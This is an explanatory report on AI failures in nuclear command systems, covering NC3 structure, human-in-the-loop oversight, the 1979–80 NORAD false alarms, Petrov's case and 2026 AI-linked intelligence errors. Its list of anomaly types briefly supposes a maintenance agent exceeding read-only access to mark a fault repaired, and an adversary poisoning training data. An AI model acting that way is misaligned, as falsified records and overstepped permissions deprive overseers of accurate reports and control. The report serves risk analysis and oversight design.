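# Preparing for AI failures in nuclear command systems: detection, training and human intervention

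## What is a nuclear command system, and what is an AI anomaly in one?

A nuclear command system, usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), is the people, machines and procedures through which a government's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to the forces that hold them. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an American system of over 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, that grew piecemeal from the 1950s onward without a single design. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The United States publishes far more than the other eight, so most public knowledge of how such systems work is about the American one.

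An AI anomaly is an output or action of an artificial intelligence component that is wrong, unexplained or outside the component's permitted use, whatever the cause. The definition is deliberately broad because an officer on duty sees only the output, and engineers may need days to establish whether a bad sensor, a software update or an intruder caused it.

### One warning in, one order out

The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces and world events. Planning produces and revises the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation before a leader chooses among those options. Force direction turns the choice into orders to launch, to stop or to disable a weapon. Force management is the ongoing work of assigning and training crews and maintaining the weapons.

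Suppose an adversary fires an intercontinental missile at the United States over the Arctic. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines burn out, the missile coasts, and large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere track it. The data reach the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, where people have to judge whether the sensors are showing a real launch. This detection, tracking and assessment is called situation monitoring, and it uses up some of the little time available, because the whole flight takes less than thirty minutes.

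Officers who find the warning credible bring in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha. The Center is the main hub serving the president and the most senior defence officials, and STRATCOM runs nuclear operations. Only the president can order nuclear use. The president confers with advisers and chooses from options that planners prepared in advance, with tens of minutes at best and perhaps far fewer, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

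The order then goes out as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the ground stations, aircraft take over. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes one of these aircraft, the E-6B, which trails a long wire antenna to reach submerged submarines and can itself send launch commands to the silos. Force management comes before this chain, preparing the crew to act on the message and keeping the missile in working order.

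The weakest step in the sequence is judging whether the warning is real. A sensor can err in ways that its own data do not reveal, so the United States checks warnings against sensors that work on different physical principles. The military calls this dual phenomenology; a plainer name is two-sensor confirmation. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflected radio waves. Sunlight glinting off high cloud might fool the satellite, but it would not produce a radar echo.

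The check takes time, because the radar can't detect the missile until it rises into view. It also depends on where the missile comes from. Hays notes that the United States has shut down the radars in Texas and Georgia that faced south, which suggests that a second sensor could take longer to check a warning from that direction, or never check it at all. Finally, the check depends on the two streams of data staying separate until a person compares them. A fault in a program or display that both streams pass through would make them agree without confirming the attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and computer faults of roughly this sort, outside the sensors themselves, put false attacks on American screens in 1979 and 1980. An AI program that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment would be another point where a single fault could affect both streams.

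A nuclear command system must ensure that forces can always use the weapons when the president orders it (positive control) and that nobody can ever use them otherwise (negative control). Officials call these requirements "always/never". They are in tension, because a lock that stops an impostor can also delay a valid order. An AI anomaly can undermine positive control by sending a valid order down a dead communications line, or negative control by generating or passing on an unauthorised message.

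Positive and negative control do not protect against the case that worries many analysts most, in which a false warning persuades a president to order a launch. The order is valid, the codes match, and the crews carry it out correctly, so both kinds of control have worked as intended. Preventing such a launch depends on the quality of the information and the time people have to doubt it.

### What AI does in the American system

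How much AI is already in NC3 depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI, including rule-based programs, have been part of nuclear operations for decades. In a rule-based program, engineers write down the conditions, and the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning systems derive their patterns from data, and even their makers may struggle to explain a particular result. Large language models, which produce text, are machine-learning systems, as are most AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

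Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, seems to contradict them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), where he saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the US, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. But even for modern machine learning (ML), his claim was too strong when he made it. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had told the Senate of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The fairest reading is that the US has stated its intention, but most of the modern systems it refers to are not known to be in service.

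Situation monitoring has the clearest examples of systems already in use. Missile-warning systems run rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to operators to validate. Mishra and Reiner also list Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Their evidence is a 2021 news report, which is old for this field.

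Other monitoring tools are still being planned or developed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, sought a broader system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it as a missile-defence project, and nobody has confirmed a role for it in nuclear warning. According to *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same story, the system should merge live video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports, and issue alerts with a confidence rating within five seconds of receiving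 new data. It should also pass data directly to automated command systems, so some of its conclusions could reach another machine before any person has looked at them.

Other ideas are further off and have no set date. Hays describes a future network in which AI would divide tracking work among American and allied radars in real time. Agahi suggests using AI to monitor the sensors and flag readings that indicate a broken instrument, so AI could help prevent false alarms as well as cause them.

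The public record on AI in planning and decision-making consists of stated aims. Cotton said in 2024 that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". If a president asked how to carry out a course of action, for example, Cotton wanted to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He was also firm that STRATCOM would never have a machine that takes over the launch decision, like the one in the film *WarGames*.

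One proposed use of AI in force direction is to choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, told a 2025 conference that AI should do this because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred routes an enemy had compromised. He was describing what he would envision and did not announce a programme.

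Force management draws less attention, but AI may well be used there first. Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures as an existing use, but the research they cite comes from an army laboratory with a general remit, so it is weak evidence about NC3. For the ageing Minuteman III missiles, the air force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data now held in some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's August 2026 report *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

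The Pentagon is adopting nuclear AI at a modest pace. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though they mention progress with AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Two months later, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks the Pentagon was taking on alongside NC3 modernisation (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

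AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The intelligence analysis that Scharre and Depp list as a priority also informs a president's advisers before they meet. *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (Shanahan, 2026) mainly argues that the gravest risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, more than from AI with authority over weapons. In 2025, Shanahan had warned that leaders might not know that AI had contributed to what they were reading. Even a complete inventory of AI inside NC3 would not cover this influence.

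### The other eight states

Outside the United States, there is little public evidence beyond declarations, such as China's 2024 agreement with Washington that humans should keep control of nuclear use. Governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Such declarations cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, so they don't show whether a state's warning centre uses machine learning to classify radar tracks.

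Shanahan names no AI component in service in the nuclear command systems of Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but these systems are so secret that we can infer little from this about whether any exist. He observes that in some of these countries the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred than in the United States. If he is right, AI that those countries adopt for conventional war could spread more easily into nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz go further and consider how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, though their argument is about what a state might choose to do and isn't evidence that any state has done it.

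### In the loop and on the loop

American officers answer most questions about nuclear AI by assuring people that there will be a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person is confused or runs out of time and does nothing, a system with a human on the loop goes ahead with the action, while one with a human in the loop does not.

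Governments do not share these definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop". SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists both phrases, along with "human control" and "meaningful human control", among terms that still lack an agreed meaning, and finds that this is holding back common standards. The officers at the 2025 conference also moved between the two terms, saying that humans would always be in the loop, or at least on it.

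In his 2025 statement, Cotton promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning stage, where it is harder to say what the human would be approving. A program that discards false tracks makes thousands of small choices, and nobody can approve each one. Neuman said that if the data going into an AI system are corrupt, there is no way of telling whether the output is right, so a human must be there to make sure that it is. But a human who sees only that output can judge it no better than the machine can, and so needs another source to compare it with and enough time to do so.

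### Seven ways to go wrong

AI anomalies sort by cause into seven kinds. The examples are hypothetical except where a source is named.

- Bad or outdated input: a tracking program works perfectly on a radar position file that nobody has corrected, and computes the wrong course. Agahi's real case comes from conventional war. She cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, in warning against AI-generated assessments whose underlying intelligence nobody has adequately verified.
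- Unfamiliar conditions: a classifier that learned from ordinary ballistic launches meets a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres on its way down, and labels it an aircraft.
- Invented content: a language model summarising the night's intelligence adds a sentence about bombers dispersing that appears in none of the reports.
- Change after an update: a new version of a filter scores better overall than the old one, yet now ignores a type of faint signal that the crew had learned to rely on.
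- Tampering: an adversary slips doctored images into the training data, so that the finished system overlooks one model of missile launcher.
- An agent exceeding its permissions: a maintenance agent with leave to read missile records marks a fault as repaired in order to complete its task. Shanahan warned in 2025 that it would be much harder to enforce what agents must not do than to point them at a job.
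- A sound output that people misread: a program reports 95 per cent confidence that an object is a missile, and an officer passes this on as 95 per cent confidence in an attack. The missile is real, and it is a test.

The last kind involves no fault in the software, so software testing will not find it. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch, which machines may do well, from judging whether the launch is a threat, which takes political and military context that they may lack.

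Several kinds of anomaly can occur together. Shanahan describes cascading errors, in which a small mistake in one model becomes an input to the next and grows. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to miss problems that it does not flag. The second tendency matters because an anomaly can occur without an alarm. If a filter wrongly removes a real missile, operators see nothing unusual, whereas a false track that gets through sets off an alarm and prompts people to ask questions.

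### Responding to an anomaly

Computer-security teams handle an incident in five stages that also suit an AI anomaly: prepare, detect, contain, recover and learn. In the preparation stage, before the AI component enters service, its owners decide who may overrule it or switch it off, under what conditions, and how the crew will work without it. Detection happens when somebody recognises that an output is wrong or cannot be explained.

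Containment stops the damage from spreading. A company can take a suspect server offline for an afternoon, but an NC3 warning centre cannot stop watching for missiles, because positive control allows no gaps. Switching off a component is therefore safe only if there is a fallback mode, meaning a practised way of doing the same job without it. Containment also has to reach people, because removing a program does not change what officers believe once its false assessment has gone to five command posts.

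Recovery means finding the cause, repairing or replacing the component, and testing it before anyone relies on it again. Learning means changing the design, procedures or training to keep the failure from happening again, and alerting other units that run the same software.

It is unclear whether any nuclear-armed state has published a plan that takes AI in its NC3 through these stages. Of the public documents, Cotton's statement sets out only a principle. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that STRATCOM, the Pentagon and the agency responsible for the warheads jointly write standard guidance for assessing the risks, which would normally come before a response plan. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI integration was under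 way but the safety and security frameworks to manage it were not. In November 2026, Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still treated human control as a broad political principle that governments had yet to turn into operational safeguards.

These make a published American plan unlikely, but they cannot rule out a secret one. Nuclear units almost certainly have unpublished procedures for faulty equipment in general. It is harder to guess whether people following those procedures would recognise a false assessment as a fault if it were well written and confidently worded.

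## How did crews handle earlier computer failures in missile warning?

American missile-warning crews had a series of false alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. The most serious came from computers reporting attacks that no sensor had detected. None of the equipment used machine learning, but the officers on duty faced the same problem that a faulty AI component would create. Their screens showed incoming missiles, and they had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. The main official account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). Declassified memos have since added to it and in places contradicted it.

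### Three levels of conference

Four command posts assessed missile warnings: NORAD, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The warning satellites and the new coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its results to the other three posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare what NORAD's computers showed about a submarine attack with data received directly from the sensors.

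When a signal was ambiguous, the posts opened a telephone conference at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers reviewed what the sensors had detected until NORAD's commander judged whether it threatened North America. If he thought it might, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces began preparing to survive an attack. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president.

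Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents over those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

These figures work out to about four display conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980, so the crews had a lot of practice at dismissing signals. But all 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real physical event or a change in how a sensor was set up. False data from a broken computer or communications device were much rarer, so the crews had little experience of computers reporting something that no sensor had detected. NORAD's spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year, and NORAD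 had kept no records of it before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the command center included him in these calls.

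He had also been on the line on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan) that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. "Technically", he wrote, the duty officer should have opened a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered the call but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

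Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported an accurate track with high confidence, but the object was space debris. The confidence applied to the tracking, not to whether an attack was under way, and a frightened listener could easily miss the difference.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

The third conference came from a software test. Engineers at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex had planned to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. The simulated attack got into the live warning system, which automatically passed it to the other command posts, as designed. NORAD's own display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles.

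Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion, because the test software's output had moved "inexplicably" to the regular display. After four months of investigation, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

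Crews handled the NORAD false alarm of November 9, 1979 well. In a memo to Carter attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed within sixty seconds that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. The conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. By then ten fighters were taking off, as was the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

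Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter in a top-secret memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is more likely, even though he had a reason to be reassuring, because the memo was secret and whole bomber wings would have heard the orders.

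NORAD knew the danger of testing on the live system. Its briefers told Hart that it had asked for a separate test computer but the request had failed for lack of funds. NORAD still lacked one when test data entered the system twice more, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test.

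For the second of these tests, the organisers warned every user 72 hours ahead, switched on lights marking the test and kept a voice line open between the posts. Everyone involved recognised the error immediately. Neither incident went beyond a display conference, and no forces reacted. The November precautions had not kept test data out of the live system, but the crews now had the information to recognise it.

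### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The next failure involved a filler message that NORAD constantly sent the other posts to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared messages for transmission apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

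NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so the officers with the best information never saw the false numbers. They also could not check what the other posts were seeing. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland post's showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody raised an alert.

Six days later the false numbers lasted longer. The times below come from a 2023 article by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who reconstructed the night's events from declassified documents on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He took the hour, in Washington time, from the senators and most of the minutes from a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*.

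| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:21 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that do not threaten North America, then clears within seconds. |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the count jumps, reaching 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sounds the klaxon. Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines. |
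| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
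| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

The sources disagree on several points, some of them important. Hart and Goldwater write that before the klaxon sounded, SAC telephoned NORAD about the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. Podvig found this in no other account. If Hart and Goldwater are right, the controller sent the crews to their aircraft after NORAD had told SAC that it saw nothing.

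The decision to call the higher conference at 2:49 is the hardest to explain. According to the senators, every post was already convinced that the data were wrong, and the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, states that the Pentagon raised the level and then asked for NORAD's assessment, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet ruled out a threat. Podvig considers the senators' version far too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the information as false nine minutes earlier.

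Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because the higher conference had begun, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. Much earlier that night, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off near Washington. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, the missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's consoles by then, and the senior watch officer told the aircraft to hold. Neither the launch nor the hold depended on anyone finding the fault.

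The false numbers may also have reached the White House. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report roughly 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, although Gates blamed exercise tapes, which are associated with the November incident.

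### The error returns

NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed six and the Maryland post's showed 2,020.

Two minutes later SAC sounded the klaxon again, and crews started their engines for the second time that week. The Pentagon opened a display conference. Within another minute and a half, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. False numbers kept appearing for ten more minutes, and SAC kept its alert going until the seventeenth minute.

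*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists 6 June as another threat assessment conference, which would bring the total to five. This is probably wrong, since the senators do not count it and a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below that level.

The engineers also never fully proved that the suspected chip caused the fault, though it is the likely cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Podvig points out that a chip inserting random 2s does not quite explain a display of six missiles, or of 9,000.

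### How the crews knew

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that on 3 June every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They reached this conclusion because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts' displays did not match.

The lack of sensor warnings was easy to notice because, as Brown explained to Carter, sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. It was also the strongest of the three clues because the faulty chip could not affect the sensors.

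Judging whether the pattern made sense required knowing how an attack would unfold. In an earlier case, in June 1978, a computer error at a radar set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item* that this radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Other sensors would have detected real missiles first, so an attack had looked very unlikely from the beginning.

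Two of the three clues in 1980 depended on the fault being crude. The chip inserted random digits, so the result was absurd and differed from post to post. An AI program that wrongly combined satellite and radar data would be more likely to produce one plausible attack and show it at every post. The only remaining clue would be that the sensors had detected nothing, and officers would notice this only if they could still see the raw data separately. Podvig adds that telephoning NORAD might not help if the people there did not know how the program had produced what was on the screen.

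### The repairs

After 3 June the command posts kept a secure telephone line open, so that officers could overrule a false display by voice. NORAD soon moved its warning output to a backup computer. The more lasting changes, which the senators and the GAO describe, dealt with the weaknesses that the chip had exposed:

- NORAD added programs that followed each message through preparation and checked that what went out matched what had gone in.
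- It put a display in its own command post showing what it was sending to the others, with an alarm for any message that reported attacking missiles.
- It replaced the filler message with one that gave only the state of the lines and had no space for a number of missiles.
- SAC changed its duty officer's instructions. He had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack; now, under most conditions, he was to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

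NORAD also got its separate test computer, housed in a $16 million off-site facility in Colorado Springs. The facility did the same job as the computers in the mountain but had no electrical connection to them, so engineers could test new software without using the live system. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual twelve to eighteen, and the facility began work on 29 September 1980. It was a direct response to the November 1979 failure, but it would not have prevented the June alerts, which came from a part wearing out in service.

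Less is public about what officers had to do differently. The Pentagon's operations director clarified the interim warning procedures in a message on 12 June and a conference call the next day, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980). The government declassified that memo in January 2025 but withheld the procedures. Budura's paper describes one of them, under which SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD reported enough confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it.

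### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the electronics had produced false information but "the human part correctly evaluated it", and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They also defended the decision to start the bombers' engines. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained the reasoning to Carter. In the 1950s and 1960s, some armed bombers were always in the air. By 1980 they waited on the ground, where missiles could destroy them, so crews had to get ready on any warning, however unlikely it later proved to be. Starting an engine is reversible, and Brown saw no chance that anyone would do something irreversible based on ambiguous computer data.

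Podvig objects that the officers had good evidence of a false alarm from the start but kept following their checklists. He thinks nobody should have convened even the display conferences, and he finds no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference. He also cannot justify SAC's second klaxon on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing false messages, or SAC's staying on alert for thirteen minutes after the conference ended. No checklist allowed an officer to declare that he did not trust the display and could not explain what it showed, and none of the officers improvised a way to do so.

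The timings support Podvig's position on stopping the alarm. By Brown's account, the right people recognised the false indication within two or three minutes, yet on 3 June the response lasted more than half an hour and grew after NORAD had called the data false. The senators' evidence that the crews recognised the error so quickly also comes from interviews held afterwards, with people who had good reason to remember it that way.

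He is less convincing when he writes as if crews always followed the checklists. In October 1979 the duty officer rightly held off making a call that, in Odom's view, procedure required. But had the missile been real, that decision would have kept the president's advisers out of the discussion during the few minutes available. Officers who are quick to doubt false warnings may also doubt a real one, and Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

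Hart and Goldwater worried about this too, noting "an air of confusion" after the posts had identified the false data. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data, whether any checklist could cover every case, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between checklists and judgement. Their report leaves these questions open. They did recommend keeping responsibility for deciding whether the country is under attack separate from responsibility for responding.

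Luck also helped. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alerts could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a time of serious tension with Moscow. He also thinks that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting faults in the organisation. The record from 1979 and 1980 shows that crews could recognise a crude computer error in peacetime, when they had working sensors to check it against, but it provides little evidence of how they would have done in a crisis.

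### Petrov's five missiles

The best-known case of an officer disbelieving a warning computer occurred on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

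Petrov later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. His position was harder than that of the Americans in 1980. They could see that their sensors had detected no attack, but Petrov's false signal came from the sensors themselves, and ground radars could not confirm or contradict it for some minutes. He had to rely on a sensible assumption about how the United States would attack, which would have been wrong in the case of a small first strike aimed at Soviet leaders.

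Nobody can show that Petrov saved the world by himself, as the popular version has it. He had no authority to launch anything. His report was one step in a chain of command whose senior officers had other sources of information, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had called the attack real. Much of the story also depends on interviews he gave years later. Podvig writes only that Petrov "apparently" reasoned this way, and that the truth is a bit more complicated. Podvig's own argument does not depend on Petrov having saved the world. He writes that having a person in the loop "won't really help you" if that person cannot reach a conclusion like Petrov's.

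## Do people catch the errors of AI systems they work with?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, commanders across the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. They made plans to intercept the ship. The report was wrong, and the analyst who wrote it had relied on a chatbot. CNN made the case public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

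The case is relevant to nuclear command because officers nearly used force against a nuclear-armed state's ship because of an AI error, in the kind of intelligence report that also reaches a president's advisers. However, the chatbot was not part of a nuclear command system, and it made a claim about cargo rather than giving a missile warning.

### Who could have stopped the ship report

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, gives the fullest account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest that came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then also used AI to put the finding into the standard format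 of an intelligence report, and circulated the report.

The analyst had the first chance to catch the error. Someone with details of the manifest could have compared them with the chatbot's answer, looked up the intercepts it drew on, or asked a specialist in nuclear materials. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst tried any of these.

Formatting the chatbot's answer as a standard intelligence report removed a reason to doubt it. People may doubt an answer in a chat window, but military decision-makers are used to treating standard intelligence reports as reliable. If the report had included a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they would have known what to check. It apparently had no such note, since officials learned of the AI's role only when they went back to examine the report.

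A supervisor or second analyst might have caught the error before release, but the public accounts don't mention any review at that stage. After release, the planners could have asked for a second source on the cargo, as missile-warning crews ask for a second sensor. Forwarding the report to more commands could not provide a second source, although hearing the same claim from several officers may feel like confirmation.

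Officials found the mistake only when they looked at the report more closely, while armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. If they had not found it then, the next evidence about the cargo would have come from boarding the ship.

Much of this remains uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering that AI had produced the report, while Ynet credits officials in general. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN's story doesn't explain how the error was discovered. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" depends on an unnamed source. The Pentagon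 did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to get full access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), but their letter cites press reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know what the analyst was thinking. An analyst who doubted the chatbot but had only ten minutes left would send out the same report as one who trusted it. A course on the limits of chatbots would do little to prevent errors caused by that kind of time pressure.

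One error caught late also doesn't show how often people catch such errors. If nobody had rechecked a false report on a less dramatic subject, it would still be on file as true.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 involved a different kind of error. The building had once been part of a military site, and American records still listed it as one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

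Most of the people killed were children. The strike came on the first day of a campaign, when American forces hit about 1,000 targets. The military chose targets in the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven merges satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture, ranks targets, and proposes a unit and a weapon for each. An officer can then approve a strike by clicking on a screen.

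Accounts of the AI's part in the strike have changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". Klare also cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays the review's findings, which list flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. The headline overstates these findings by naming only AI. By late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which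 also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

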